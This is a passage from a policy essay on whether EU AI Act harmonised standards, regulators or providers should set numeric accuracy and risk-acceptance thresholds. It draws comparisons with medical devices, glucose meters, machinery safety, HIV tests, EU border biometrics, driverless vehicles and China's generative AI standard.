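The text may change before then, but it is hard to predict by how much. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the two bodies skip the final vote on their AI standards if the enquiry has a positive result, and leave the comments for the next version. Critics who want the risk management standard to limit providers' freedom may then have to wait for a second edition.

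A failed enquiry can delay a standard by some months without stopping it. The draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026, when too few national members voted for it and ETUC counted 1,288 comments. JTC 21 revised it, CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

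### The precedent from medical devices

Medical device makers have worked under a similar rule for years. Their international risk management standard, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to establish criteria for risk acceptability and lets them set the acceptable levels. The scope of its 2019 edition contains the same sentence as the AI draft, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". JTC 21 also took its definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971.

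This freedom makes sense in medicine because the acceptable risk depends on the device. Surgeons may accept a substantial risk of death from an implant that treats fatal heart disease, but nobody would accept that risk from a thermometer. A single maximum risk for all devices would either ban the implant or permit a dangerous thermometer. ISO 14971 covers both products because it standardises the process for managing risk but does not set the acceptable level.

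European law did not fully allow this freedom. The 2012 European edition, EN ISO 14971:2012, kept the international text of 2007 but added annexes comparing it with the three EU medical device directives then in force. The annexes listed seven points on which the standard fell short of the directives, including the manufacturer's freedom to decide which risks were acceptable. The standard let manufacturers set a threshold and suggested that only risks above it needed to be weighed against the device's benefits. The directives required manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible and to weigh all remaining risks together against the benefits.

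Suppose an infusion pump has a fault that seriously injures 1 patient in 100,000, and the manufacturer's criterion is 1 in 50,000. Under the international text, the manufacturer could call the risk acceptable and stop. Under the directives, meeting its own criterion was not enough, and the manufacturer had to fit a cheap sensor if doing so would halve the risk. The annexes also rejected reducing risks only to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", in so far as this allowed manufacturers to consider cost.

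Manufacturers could therefore follow every clause of the standard and still fail to meet the law on these points. "As far as possible" was also difficult to apply literally, because a designer can nearly always add another alarm or guard, and at some point the additions make a device worse to use.

Legislators and standards bodies each provided part of the solution. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio, so a manufacturer doesn't have to add an alarm that would distract nurses from more serious problems. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 still let manufacturers set criteria, but required the policy behind them to reflect the applicable regulations and take account of the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. A European amendment of 2021 added annexes making clear that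 a manufacturer's policy must comply with the Regulation's safety requirements. The Commission cited the amended standard in the Official Journal in 2022.

Device manufacturers in the EU kept the right to set their own acceptability criteria, within legal limits. This is encouraging for supporters of provider-set thresholds, because the EU examined that right closely and did not abolish it. But the dispute was mostly about whether a manufacturer may stop improving a device once it meets the manufacturer's own criterion. It produced no official view of how much risk is too much, so two manufacturers of similar pumps can still set different criteria.

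The same dispute could arise under the AI Act, because Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risk as far as technically feasible. If a provider's criterion allows its software to miss 5% of melanomas, and a feasible change would reduce this to 3% without other disadvantages, meeting the criterion does not excuse the provider from making the change. Annex ZA, which maps prEN 18228 to the Act, would be the obvious place to clarify this.

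### A self-certification in practice

There are few public examples of a developer setting thresholds for a high-risk AI system and then reporting the results. One is *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in which Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) certified a system that recognises emotions from faces. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor's expression as they watch a film. The software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes accordingly. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, although an error in this system only changes how the film continues.

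The researchers rebuilt the installation's original model and assessed it with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering six aspects of trustworthy AI, and they completed it for reliability and fairness. Their initial analysis rated these and other aspects as medium risk, but they lacked the time to investigate the others. The rebuilt model was right in 53.88% of cases. Its confidence in its answers averaged only about 27%, compared with the 25% that a model with no information would assign to each of the four emotions.

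They then added training data, labelled the faces by apparent race, gender and age, and built a larger model. Its accuracy was 68.19%, above their minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded on this basis that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

The 60% minimum would have ruled out the first model, but the researchers don't explain why they chose 60% rather than 55% or 70%, or record whether they chose it before seeing the results. A criterion for the confidence figure would also have been useful. If 78.7% is the average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time.

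The fairness criteria are even less definite. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people. The researchers considered the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable but did not state the limit of the acceptable range. For people over 70, accuracy was 45.61%, well below the minimum for the system as a whole. They accepted this because they could not find more training data and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They also accepted 54.89% accuracy on blurred images, reasoning that the operator can control blur.

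Some of these judgements show why it helps to know how a system will be used. The installation has a fixed camera, so a weakness with blurred images probably matters little, but it could be serious in a system that reads faces in a crowd. Autischer and colleagues say that other deployments would have to resolve the problem with older people before certification. Such distinctions would be difficult to build into a single European minimum for emotion recognition. The argument about older visitors is less convincing because, even if they are a small part of the audience, the system is wrong more often than right for those who do come.

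This was a research exercise with an art installation, and the researchers had no product to sell, so it offers little evidence about how companies behave. It was also not a legal conformity assessment. Because emotion recognition falls under biometrics, a provider who wanted to sell such a system without harmonised standards would have to go to a notified body. The exercise is a useful example of what that body might receive: careful measurements, several sensible remarks about context, and an unexplained pass mark.

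### Developers of general-purpose models

Companies such as OpenAI, which develop the most advanced general-purpose models, face the same question under different rules. Their models can write, program and do many other tasks, so they have no single intended purpose to test against, and the conformity assessment for high-risk systems does not cover them. The Act instead requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI.

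The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, lets developers define their own criteria for accepting their models' risks. For each of the main risks, a developer sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, explains why they are appropriate, and includes a safety margin. It commits not to proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, explains that the Code also requires developers to allocate responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This could help developers keep to their own thresholds, if the people who check the risks don't depend on the launch going ahead.

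### What an assessor can do about a lax criterion

The main objection to provider-set thresholds is that a provider's criteria can be clear, well documented and still too lenient. Suppose two companies submit skin cancer apps for home use. The first accepts 1 untreated melanoma per 2,000 users and therefore requires a sensitivity of 95%. The second accepts 1 per 1,000 and requires 90%. Both have a policy, criteria, a test plan and good test results. An assessor can confirm that each company followed its own rules, but the standard sets no limit on risk that the assessor could use to judge the second company's rule too lax.

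One reply from supporters of the approach is that the assessor can ask whether a feasible improvement remains, as in the dispute over medical devices. This works when the improvement has no drawbacks, but less well if the second company could reach 95% only by lowering its decision threshold and sending thousands more healthy people to a doctor. The assessor would then have to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

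The assessor can also compare the two apps with the state of the art. A notified body that handles many similar products will develop a sense of what is normal, and may refuse a certificate to an outlier. But this amounts to an unofficial threshold that providers can't read in advance and that may differ between notified bodies.

A better reply, in principle, is to examine the reasons behind the number. The second company might have derived 1 in 1,000 from the error rate of general practitioners, after consulting patients and dermatologists. Or it might have started from the 90% its software could reach and chosen the criterion to fit. An assessor doesn't need an official figure to reject the second explanation. But this works only if the company is required to produce evidence for the criterion as well as for the test result. If the final standard covers that evidence only in an informative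 annex, an assessor will have a weaker basis for requesting it.

Providers will have respectable reasons for some lax criteria. Medical device law helps in assessing such reasons because it requires manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits, and the same patient usually bears the risk and receives the benefit. A person with a suspicious mole may reasonably prefer an imperfect app to a six-month wait for an appointment. This reasoning does not carry over well to software that sorts job applications. The employer saves time, but a wrongful rejection harms the applicant, so a large benefit to the employer is a poor reason for the applicant to accept a higher error rate.

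Recruitment software is also subject only to internal control, so a weak justification can go unchallenged until a market surveillance authority asks to see the file.

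## The case for thresholds in harmonised standards

The company that accepts 1 untreated melanoma per 1,000 users, and so requires a sensitivity of only 90%, can do this because there is no official threshold. If a harmonised standard required 95% for home apps, the company could still ignore the standard, but it would lose the presumption of conformity and would have to explain why a lower figure was good enough. An assessor would no longer have to invent a figure for comparison. A threshold in a standard is therefore less rigid than a legal minimum, because a provider can depart from it for good reasons.

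### What standards bodies can offer

A usable pass mark involves decisions about metrics, the decision threshold, the patients in the test and the treatment of statistical uncertainty. Few legislators could make these decisions themselves, and a provider has a commercial interest in the result. JTC 21 has a lot of expertise to draw on. ETUC put the number of participants eligible for a survey of the committee in spring 2025 at 195. A presentation published by the Council of the EU includes researchers, consumers and NGOs among the people who agree on the content of the standards. The Commission's AI Office also joins the working groups and assesses whether the drafts meet the Commission's request. (Whether such a committee should decide how many missed cancers are tolerable is partly a political question, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development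 of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness about its work.)

The drafts then go to the national standards bodies of 34 countries, which comment and vote. The rules CEN prints on each draft require all 34 to adopt the finished standard without alteration, so a provider would face the same threshold in Lisbon and Helsinki. Two notified bodies would also be less likely to reach opposite verdicts on the same system. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists the usual benefits of such standards: less legal uncertainty, equal conditions of competition, and lower costs because companies don't each have to develop their own solution. It adds that there is still little understanding of how the AI standards will affect different industries.

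Supporters also argue that standards bodies can revise a number faster than a legislature can. This is plausible for an existing standard. CEN-CENELEC expect JTC 21 to start on the next version of its AI standards immediately after publishing the first. But JTC 21 has been slow to produce first editions, missing both the April 2025 deadline in the Commission's original request of May 2023 and the 31 August 2025 deadline in the request that replaced it. Meanwhile, the legislature amended the AI Act, partly because the standards were late.

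### What the Commission asked for

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871 and known as M/613. It covers ten subjects, including accuracy (section 2.6).

That section names Article 15(3), which requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, as the provision to support. A standard could support it with little more than a template for the instructions for use. But section 2.6 also calls for specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy", and it's hard to see how a standard could ensure an appropriate level if it accepted any level a provider declared. The same sentence calls for providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This suggests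 that the provider selects the level as well as the metric.

The last paragraph of section 2.6 comes closest to providing for numeric thresholds. Where justified, the standards must establish tools and metrics "to measure accuracy against suitably defined levels" for certain AI systems, in view of their intended purpose. The Commission didn't specify who defines the levels. JTC 21 could set them itself, for example "at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma apps used at home", or it could provide tools for each provider to measure accuracy against a level the provider chooses. Both readings fit the wording, and "where justified" lets the committee decide whether any system needs such treatment.

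M/613 permits numeric thresholds and mildly encourages them for specific systems, but it probably doesn't oblige JTC 21 to set any. Under its general requirements, the standards must include "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and they may contain specifications for particular sectors or for the biometric systems in Annex III. Where JTC 21 can't cover every intended purpose, it must at least offer a range of technical options for the manufacturer to assess.

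M/613 also affects whether authorities must presume that a provider's own figure, such as the earlier 85%, is appropriate. Annex Z, which matches each standard's clauses to the Act, must identify any requirement, or part of one, that the standard does not cover. If JTC 21 sets no pass mark, it could state in Annex Z that the level remains open to challenge, and that entry could matter more to a provider than most of the standard's main text.

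### What JTC 21 has produced

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only one of these standards cited in the Official Journal so far. After the failed enquiry, JTC 21 put the revised text to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

EN 18286 concerns how a provider organises its work. Its October 2025 draft covered responsibilities, competence, data management, verification, suppliers, changes to the system and incident reports. The draft's introduction, which CEN published, explained quality as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. For accuracy, the Act requires only an "appropriate level", so a company with an AI system for detecting skin cancer could run an excellent quality management system and still have only its own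 judgement that 90% is enough.

The accuracy standard is further behind. JTC 21 first combined accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2, the second part of its framework on trustworthy AI. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS, describes that part as containing "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. In February 2026, the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission. The committee then split up the framework. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and had no entry for accuracy.

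Accuracy is now the subject of prEN 18229-4, and robustness of Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives both projects a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft of Part 4. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, Part 4 will provide requirements and guidance on accuracy and "is not specific to any particular sector". Writing a useful number into a standard with that scope is difficult, because the same clause would have to fit both melanoma detection and exam scoring.

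The drafters can presumably reuse much of the earlier text, but the schedule is tight. EN 18286 took about a year to go from published draft to citation. If the accuracy standard took as long, JTC 21 would need to publish a draft by the end of 2026 to have the standard available when the requirements for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it before this work is finished.

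The most technical of the drafts is prEN 18281, on computer vision, which went out for enquiry in the spring of 2026. It defines more than 35 metrics, many with formulas, and relates them to tasks such as detecting objects or tracking them through a video. One of these metrics is the expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. The evaluator sorts the predictions into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each group:

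ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in group *m*, and *n* is the total. The emotion recognition system in the art installation was right 68.19% of the time with a confidence of 78.7%. If both figures are averages over the same predictions, its calibration error must be at least 10.5 percentage points, because the weighted average of the groups' gaps can't be smaller than the overall gap. The draft would make the calibration error easier to reproduce, since it requires evaluators to state how many groups they used. But its definition of the metric sets no maximum, so an assessor would still not know whether 10.5 points is too many.

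Other parts of prEN 18281 work similarly. For one tracking metric, the draft lets the evaluator choose the cut-off but requires them to report it. When some classes are much rarer than others, evaluators must use balanced accuracy or another established correction, which would expose the program that always answers "no melanoma". The draft's informative material on typical ranges of results for each task may be the closest it comes to a pass mark. Informative material contains no requirements, but assessors without an official figure could start treating the lower end of a typical range as a minimum.

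The contents page of prEN 18281 also lists no annex matching its clauses to the AI Act. Unless JTC 21 adds one, prEN 18281 seems more likely to support the accuracy standard than to provide its own presumption of conformity. Since the draft risk management standard also leaves providers to set acceptable levels, none of these texts seems likely to limit how many melanomas skin cancer detection software may miss.

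### Why the drafters specify methods

The introduction to prEN 18281 gives one reason. The standard is organised by task so that it can describe how to measure something correctly without going into the details of each use. For example, detecting a person in an image is the same task in a car's emergency braking system and in a shop's visitor counter, and the same metrics may suit both. But the consequences of missing someone are very different, so a single pass mark for the task would be wrong for at least one of them.

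Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that there is generally no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates or trade-offs across domains, and that European standards bodies tend to avoid hard normative questions. They note that international standards on software testing and machine learning have also tended to specify procedures rather than performance levels, and they expect the European accuracy standard to do the same, leaving the difficult choices to providers and eventually to enforcement agencies.

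Galisai (2026), in a white paper on the AI Act's standards, adds that AI systems behave stochastically, depend on their data and change over their lifecycle, while methods for evaluating them are still immature. Galisai proposes that general standards set out processes and evidence, and that separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe the underlying problem as balancing detail and legal clarity against the flexibility to adapt to new technology.

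These are convincing reasons not to set one number for all high-risk AI, but weaker reasons not to set one for a narrowly described product, such as an app for checking moles at home. Reluctance to answer normative questions is also a weak reason, because if the committee doesn't choose the error rate, somebody with less expertise or a greater financial interest will. Standards bodies have already set numeric limits for other products where errors can injure or kill people.

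### Home blood glucose meters

People with diabetes use meters to measure the glucose in a drop of blood, and many use the reading to decide how much insulin to inject. ISO 15197, the international standard for these meters, sets explicit accuracy limits. Its 2013 edition requires at least 95% of a meter's readings to be close to a laboratory measurement of the same person's blood, meaning within 15 mg/dL if the laboratory value is below 100 mg/dL and within 15% if it is 100 mg/dL or higher.

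A second criterion limits dangerous errors by requiring at least 99% of readings to fall into the two safest zones of the consensus error grid, a chart that classifies errors by their likely effect on treatment. If a patient's true glucose is 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, and the meter shows 180, the patient might inject insulin and lower it further. That reading falls well outside the safe zones. The zones are based on a survey of 100 doctors, so the standard includes a medical judgement about harm as well as a figure for accuracy.

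ISO 15197 also settles most of the questions that "at least 90% of melanomas" leaves open. The manufacturer must test blood from at least 100 people, measuring each sample twice with test strips from each of three production lots, and every lot has to pass. The standard sets the share of samples that must come from each range of glucose values, including very low and very high ones, so a manufacturer can't test only easy cases. A separate test checks whether ordinary users get accurate results when they follow the instructions.

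The 2003 edition allowed errors of up to 20% for glucose values of 75 mg/dL or higher. Tightening this limit to 15% didn't require new legislation, but it took ten years, which is slow compared with the development of AI.

Klonoff and colleagues, in *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors* (2018), tested whether meters sold in the United States met limits of this kind. They bought 18 models from retail outlets, covering about 90% of the systems in use between 2013 and 2015, and recruited 1,035 people. They tested each model in three studies, with an average of 115 people per study. They used the 15 mg/dL and 15% limits but required a somewhat smaller share of readings to meet them than the official standards did.

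| Result | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Passed all three studies | 6 |
| Passed two | 5 |
| Passed one | 3 |
| Passed none | 4 |

The lower requirement was reasonable, because a meter with exactly 95% of its readings inside the limits would fail a strict 95% test on 115 people about half the time. Bad luck therefore probably doesn't explain why four models failed every study. Some manufacturers have a better excuse, because many of these meters probably came onto the market under the looser 2003 limits. The results still show that a numeric standard doesn't guarantee accurate products in the shops, especially if nobody repeats the test after sale.

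A shared threshold also lets independent researchers check whether products meet it. Klonoff and colleagues could buy blood glucose meters, repeat the measurements and name the ones that failed, because there was an agreed threshold for accuracy. Researchers who wanted to do the same for skin cancer apps would first have to find out what threshold each provider had chosen, and a provider with a poor result could reply that its app was never meant to reach the figure used in the study.

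### Control systems in machinery

ISO 13849 takes a different approach, which suits products with many uses. It covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard. Its main part is a harmonised standard under EU machinery law. The standard has five performance levels, from *a* to *e*, each with a maximum hourly rate of dangerous failures. A dangerous failure is one that could stop the protection from working when someone needs it.

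The designer determines the required level from how severe the injury could be, how often or for how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm once something goes wrong.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Injury, exposure and chance of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Below 1 in 10,000 | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| *b* | Below 1 in 100,000 | Slight injury, and either rare exposure but hardly avoidable, or frequent exposure but avoidable |
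| *c* | Below 3 in 1,000,000 | Slight injury, frequent exposure, hardly avoidable; or serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| *d* | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Serious injury, and either rare exposure but hardly avoidable, or frequent exposure but avoidable |
| *e* | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Serious injury, frequent exposure, hardly avoidable |

If a worker reaches into a press every few seconds and couldn't pull a hand away in time, the guard circuit needs level *e*. A similar circuit on a machine that people rarely approach might need only level *c* or *d*. The manufacturer still has to judge severity, exposure and avoidability, and may get them wrong, but it doesn't choose the resulting failure rate. This makes a lax decision easier to challenge, because an assessor can argue that a crushed hand is a serious injury without arguing about whether one failure in a million hours is acceptable.

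This method could work for some AI systems. The questions resemble those used earlier to calculate how sensitive skin cancer software must be in each use. A standards body could use the answers to define a few risk levels and set a minimum performance for each. Providers would still describe how people use the product, which is the part of the decision where their knowledge is most useful.

The way manufacturers verify these failure rates is harder to transfer to AI. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 10 million hours through testing alone would take about 30 million failure-free hours, or more than 3,400 years with one machine. Engineers instead calculate the rate from data on how often components fail, whether a second channel takes over, and how reliably the system detects its own faults. An image classifier misses a melanoma because the image differs in some way from what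 the model has learned to recognise, not because a part has worn out, and no catalogue lists failure rates for such differences. AI thresholds will therefore have to rest mostly on test results.

### What made the numbers possible

A laboratory can check a glucose meter against an independent reference measurement. In machinery, engineers can clearly define a dangerous failure, because a guard circuit either stops the press or doesn't. Both tasks are also stable. Glucose meters served the same purpose in 2013 as in 2003, so the drafters could use a decade of experience to tighten the limits. The harm is also well understood, since doctors know the effects of a wrong insulin dose and engineers know how a press can injure a hand.

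Melanoma detection meets these conditions fairly well. A biopsy provides a reference diagnosis, but doctors don't usually biopsy moles that look harmless, so some missed cancers may never enter the data. The task changes little from year to year, and the consequences of late treatment are known. A standards body could probably agree on limits for a particular use, such as a home app, though it might first have to decide how to treat different cameras and skin types.

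Software that sorts job applications meets few of the conditions for setting a numeric threshold. No laboratory can establish whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, and employers rarely find out. The task changes with every vacancy. If a standard required 90% agreement with human recruiters' decisions, it would reward software for copying their mistakes. The drafters' preference for methods over numeric values seems justified here, at least until somebody finds a better reference than recruiters' decisions.

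Face recognition may be the best candidate in Annex III for a numeric threshold. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, NIST has measured the errors of many algorithms for years, and M/613 expressly allows specifications for biometric systems. The harm from an error differs between a boarding gate and a police investigation, but thresholds at several levels could account for that. A number would be especially useful because a provider that applies the harmonised standards in full can avoid the notified body. If the accuracy standard contains only a method, such a provider could comply fully, set a lenient limit on false matches, and put the system on the market without any outsider examining that limit.

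## The case for thresholds set by legislators and regulators

The main argument for letting public bodies set acceptance thresholds is that many of the people hurt by a lenient threshold can vote, and the people they elect can change the law. A traveller wrongly matched to someone else at a border gate, for example, had no part in setting the limit on false matches. Such travellers aren't the provider's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere, and few of them will have heard of JTC 21.

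Public bodies can also set one legal minimum for every provider, whereas a provider's own threshold binds only that provider and harmonised standards are voluntary. A common minimum keeps a careful company from losing sales to a competitor that saves money by accepting more errors. It also lets an authority act against a failing product without first proving that the provider's own threshold was unreasonable. This would help most with systems under internal control, such as recruitment software, where no outsider reviews the threshold before sale.

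The democratic part of the argument is weaker in practice than in principle. EU legislators often leave the figures to the Commission, which adopts them in an implementing act after a committee of member-state officials gives its opinion. Voters have only very indirect influence over such a committee, though still more than they have over a software company.

### Blood tests for HIV

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) is probably the closest parallel to a numeric pass mark for medical AI. It sets common specifications for tests in the highest risk class, including those for HIV and hepatitis. The European Commission can adopt such specifications where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, or where there is a public health concern. Manufacturers must follow them or show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

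For tests that look for HIV antibodies, the main requirements are:

| | Laboratory test | Rapid test |
|---|---|---|
| Infected specimens | At least 400 with HIV-1 and 100 with HIV-2 | At least 400 with HIV-1 and 100 with HIV-2 |
| Required sensitivity | 100% of these specimens | 100% of these specimens |
| Blood donors | At least 5,000 | At least 1,000 |
| Required specificity | 99.5% | 99% |
| False positives allowed at the minimum sample | 25 | 10 |

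The difference between the two error rates reflects a judgement about harm. A blood bank that misses an HIV infection may pass it to a patient, but it can check a false positive with a confirmatory test, which must produce no false positives among at least 200 donors.

If a test detects all 500 infected specimens, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 0.6% of such specimens. For HIV-2 alone, with 100 specimens, the limit is only about 3%. The requirement is still demanding, because a test that truly detects 99.9% of infected specimens would fail it about 39% of the time. It therefore puts most of the risk of an unlucky sample on the manufacturer.

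The regulation also specifies whom a test must be evaluated on. The infected specimens must include 40 from subtypes of HIV-1 other than subtype B, the main one in western Europe, and at least three of every available subtype. For laboratory tests, the donors must come from at least two donation centres, and the manufacturer must use consecutive donations, without excluding first-time donors. Self-tests must meet the same requirements as professional ones, and the manufacturer must also try them on members of the public, including at least 200 people who know they are infected and 400 who don't know their status. Under similar rules, the provider of a skin cancer app could not use a more lenient pass mark for home users or rely only on results obtained by dermatologists.

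The regulation sets some criteria without a number. In the first weeks of an infection, antibodies are only beginning to appear and every test misses some cases. For this period, the regulation requires sensitivity to "represent the state of the art". Most of the criteria for tests that detect the virus's genetic material also refer to the state of the art. The manufacturer must also compare its product directly with a state-of-the-art device that has the CE mark. The minimum can therefore rise as products improve, without an amendment to the regulation.

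The Commission based these rules on specifications from 2002, which it updated where necessary. It consulted the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, and the member states' committee on medical devices gave its opinion. Manufacturers could apply the new rules from July 2022 and had to from July 2024.

According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the industry association MedTech Europe complained that some of the required samples were very hard to obtain, but the Commission kept disputed parts of the draft. This is some evidence that a public body can keep a demanding test when the companies that have to pass it object. It doesn't show that the Commission was right, since a test that only large manufacturers can afford may also keep good products off the market.

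### Error limits at the EU's borders

The Entry/Exit System registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU and recognises them by their fingerprints and faces. The European Commission set the system's error limits in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019). There are separate limits for verification, which checks whether a traveller is the person on record, and identification, which searches the whole database for a match.

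| Task | Rate of false matches | Maximum rate of missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Verification by fingerprint | 0.05% | Below 0.5% |
| Verification by face | 0.05% | Below 1% |
| Identification by fingerprint | 0.1% | Below 1.5% |
| Identification by face and fingerprint together | 0.1% | Below 1% |

The decision fixes the false match rate and limits missed matches at that rate, so the operator cannot meet one limit at the expense of the other by moving the match threshold. If 100,000 genuine travellers verify their identity by face, the decision allows the system to reject up to about 1,000 of them.

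After the system goes into service, eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs it, must measure its accuracy at least once a month on data from actual border crossings. To measure false positives in identification, the software searches for a traveller after excluding the traveller's own record, so any match it returns must be wrong. It then repeats the search with the record included to see whether it finds the right person. The test is automatic, and its operators don't need access to personal data. Few providers of high-risk AI could report this much about how their systems perform after sale.

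The way eu-LISA measures false matches in verification has a weakness, though. The software compares a traveller with other people drawn at random from the database, most of whom will differ from the traveller in age, sex or origin, whereas an impostor would borrow the passport of someone who looks similar. When NIST compared similar people, one algorithm had a false match rate of 1 in 72 for older Nigerian women, almost 28 times the EU's limit of 1 in 2,000, even though NIST had used a stricter overall setting. The decision sets no separate accuracy limits for demographic groups, so the system could meet its limits on average while working badly for some of the people it registers.

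Technical specialists contributed to the decision. Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry/Exit System* reports that the company secunet assisted on behalf of Germany's information security agency. The specifications also draw on work by NIST, ISO and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the member states' Smart Borders Committee each delivered an opinion. The decision's two articles set no review date for the limits, so changing them requires another decision.

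These limits were also easier to set than a general minimum for face recognition would be. The EU was specifying a system for its own use, with one purpose, and it could regulate the quality of the cameras and images. A police force or a supermarket would use the same technology in very different conditions.

### One death in ten million hours

The EU's rules on driverless vehicles contain a number that looks much more ambitious. A footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* gives an "indicative" acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours.

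The footnote doesn't make this a legal limit. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. It may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle creates no unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. So the legislation sets the principle that the vehicle must be no worse than human driving, and the Commission suggests a number that the manufacturer may replace.

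Proving by driving alone that a vehicle meets even the suggested number would take years. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Until 2026, the EU allowed no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. A fleet of that size, driving day and night, would need more than two years to reach that total, and the manufacturer would almost certainly change the software in the meantime.

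Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, describes three ways around this problem:

- The manufacturer can simulate many traffic scenarios and weight each result by how often the scenario occurs on real roads.
- It can run a particular version of the software against complete recordings of earlier test drives, then compare the estimated collisions with those of human drivers.
- It can split the target into smaller failure rates and test each one on real roads.

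The third method calculates a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle hits a pedestrian only if its camera and radar both fail to detect the person, and that each fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together in 1 of 1,000,000. The manufacturer would need roughly 3,000 encounters without a failure to establish each sensor's rate, compared with 3 million to establish the combined rate directly. But if one cause, such as an unusual piece of clothing, can make both sensors fail, the failures aren't independent and the calculation is much too optimistic. Simulation has a similar weakness, because its results depend on whether the scenarios and sensor models are realistic. The JRC recommends combining the numerical results with qualitative arguments about safety.

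According to the JRC, the figure comes from aggregated data on current road accidents in the EU and doesn't account for what careful drivers or the best available technology can achieve. A large share of road deaths involve speeding, alcohol or distraction, so a driverless vehicle could match the average and still be considerably more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, objected to this division of work when the regulation was still a draft. It understood that approval authorities would assess the manufacturers' criteria, but argued that regulators should set the acceptable level and manufacturers should only have to show that they meet it. It wanted the level to be higher than current safety performance, to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, and to become stricter over time. It also asked for independent monitoring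 of vehicles on the road, citing the Dieselgate emissions scandal. The adopted regulation still lets manufacturers define the criteria.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change Annex II or its footnote. It mainly concerns automated valet parking systems, which it made possible to produce in unlimited numbers. On parking, the Commission moved somewhat closer to ETSC's position. The authority that approves the vehicle now sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests, and the system must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its direction of travel. The maximum speed is 30 km/h.

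The manufacturer still specifies the safety distance and the smallest road user the system must detect, both of which affect how hard the tests are. National authorities may also choose different criteria. But the public body took more control over the simplest task, which has low speeds, a limited area and a clear definition of failure, and left open-road driving to manufacturers.

### China's pass rates for generative AI

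China has set numeric thresholds for the kind of AI that Europeans often consider too general for them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The agency classes the standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports the official filing and registration of AI services, so providers have a strong reason to follow it.

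The standard lists 31 risks, from discrimination and breaches of privacy to "incitement to subvert state power", and tests for them at several points:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
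| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

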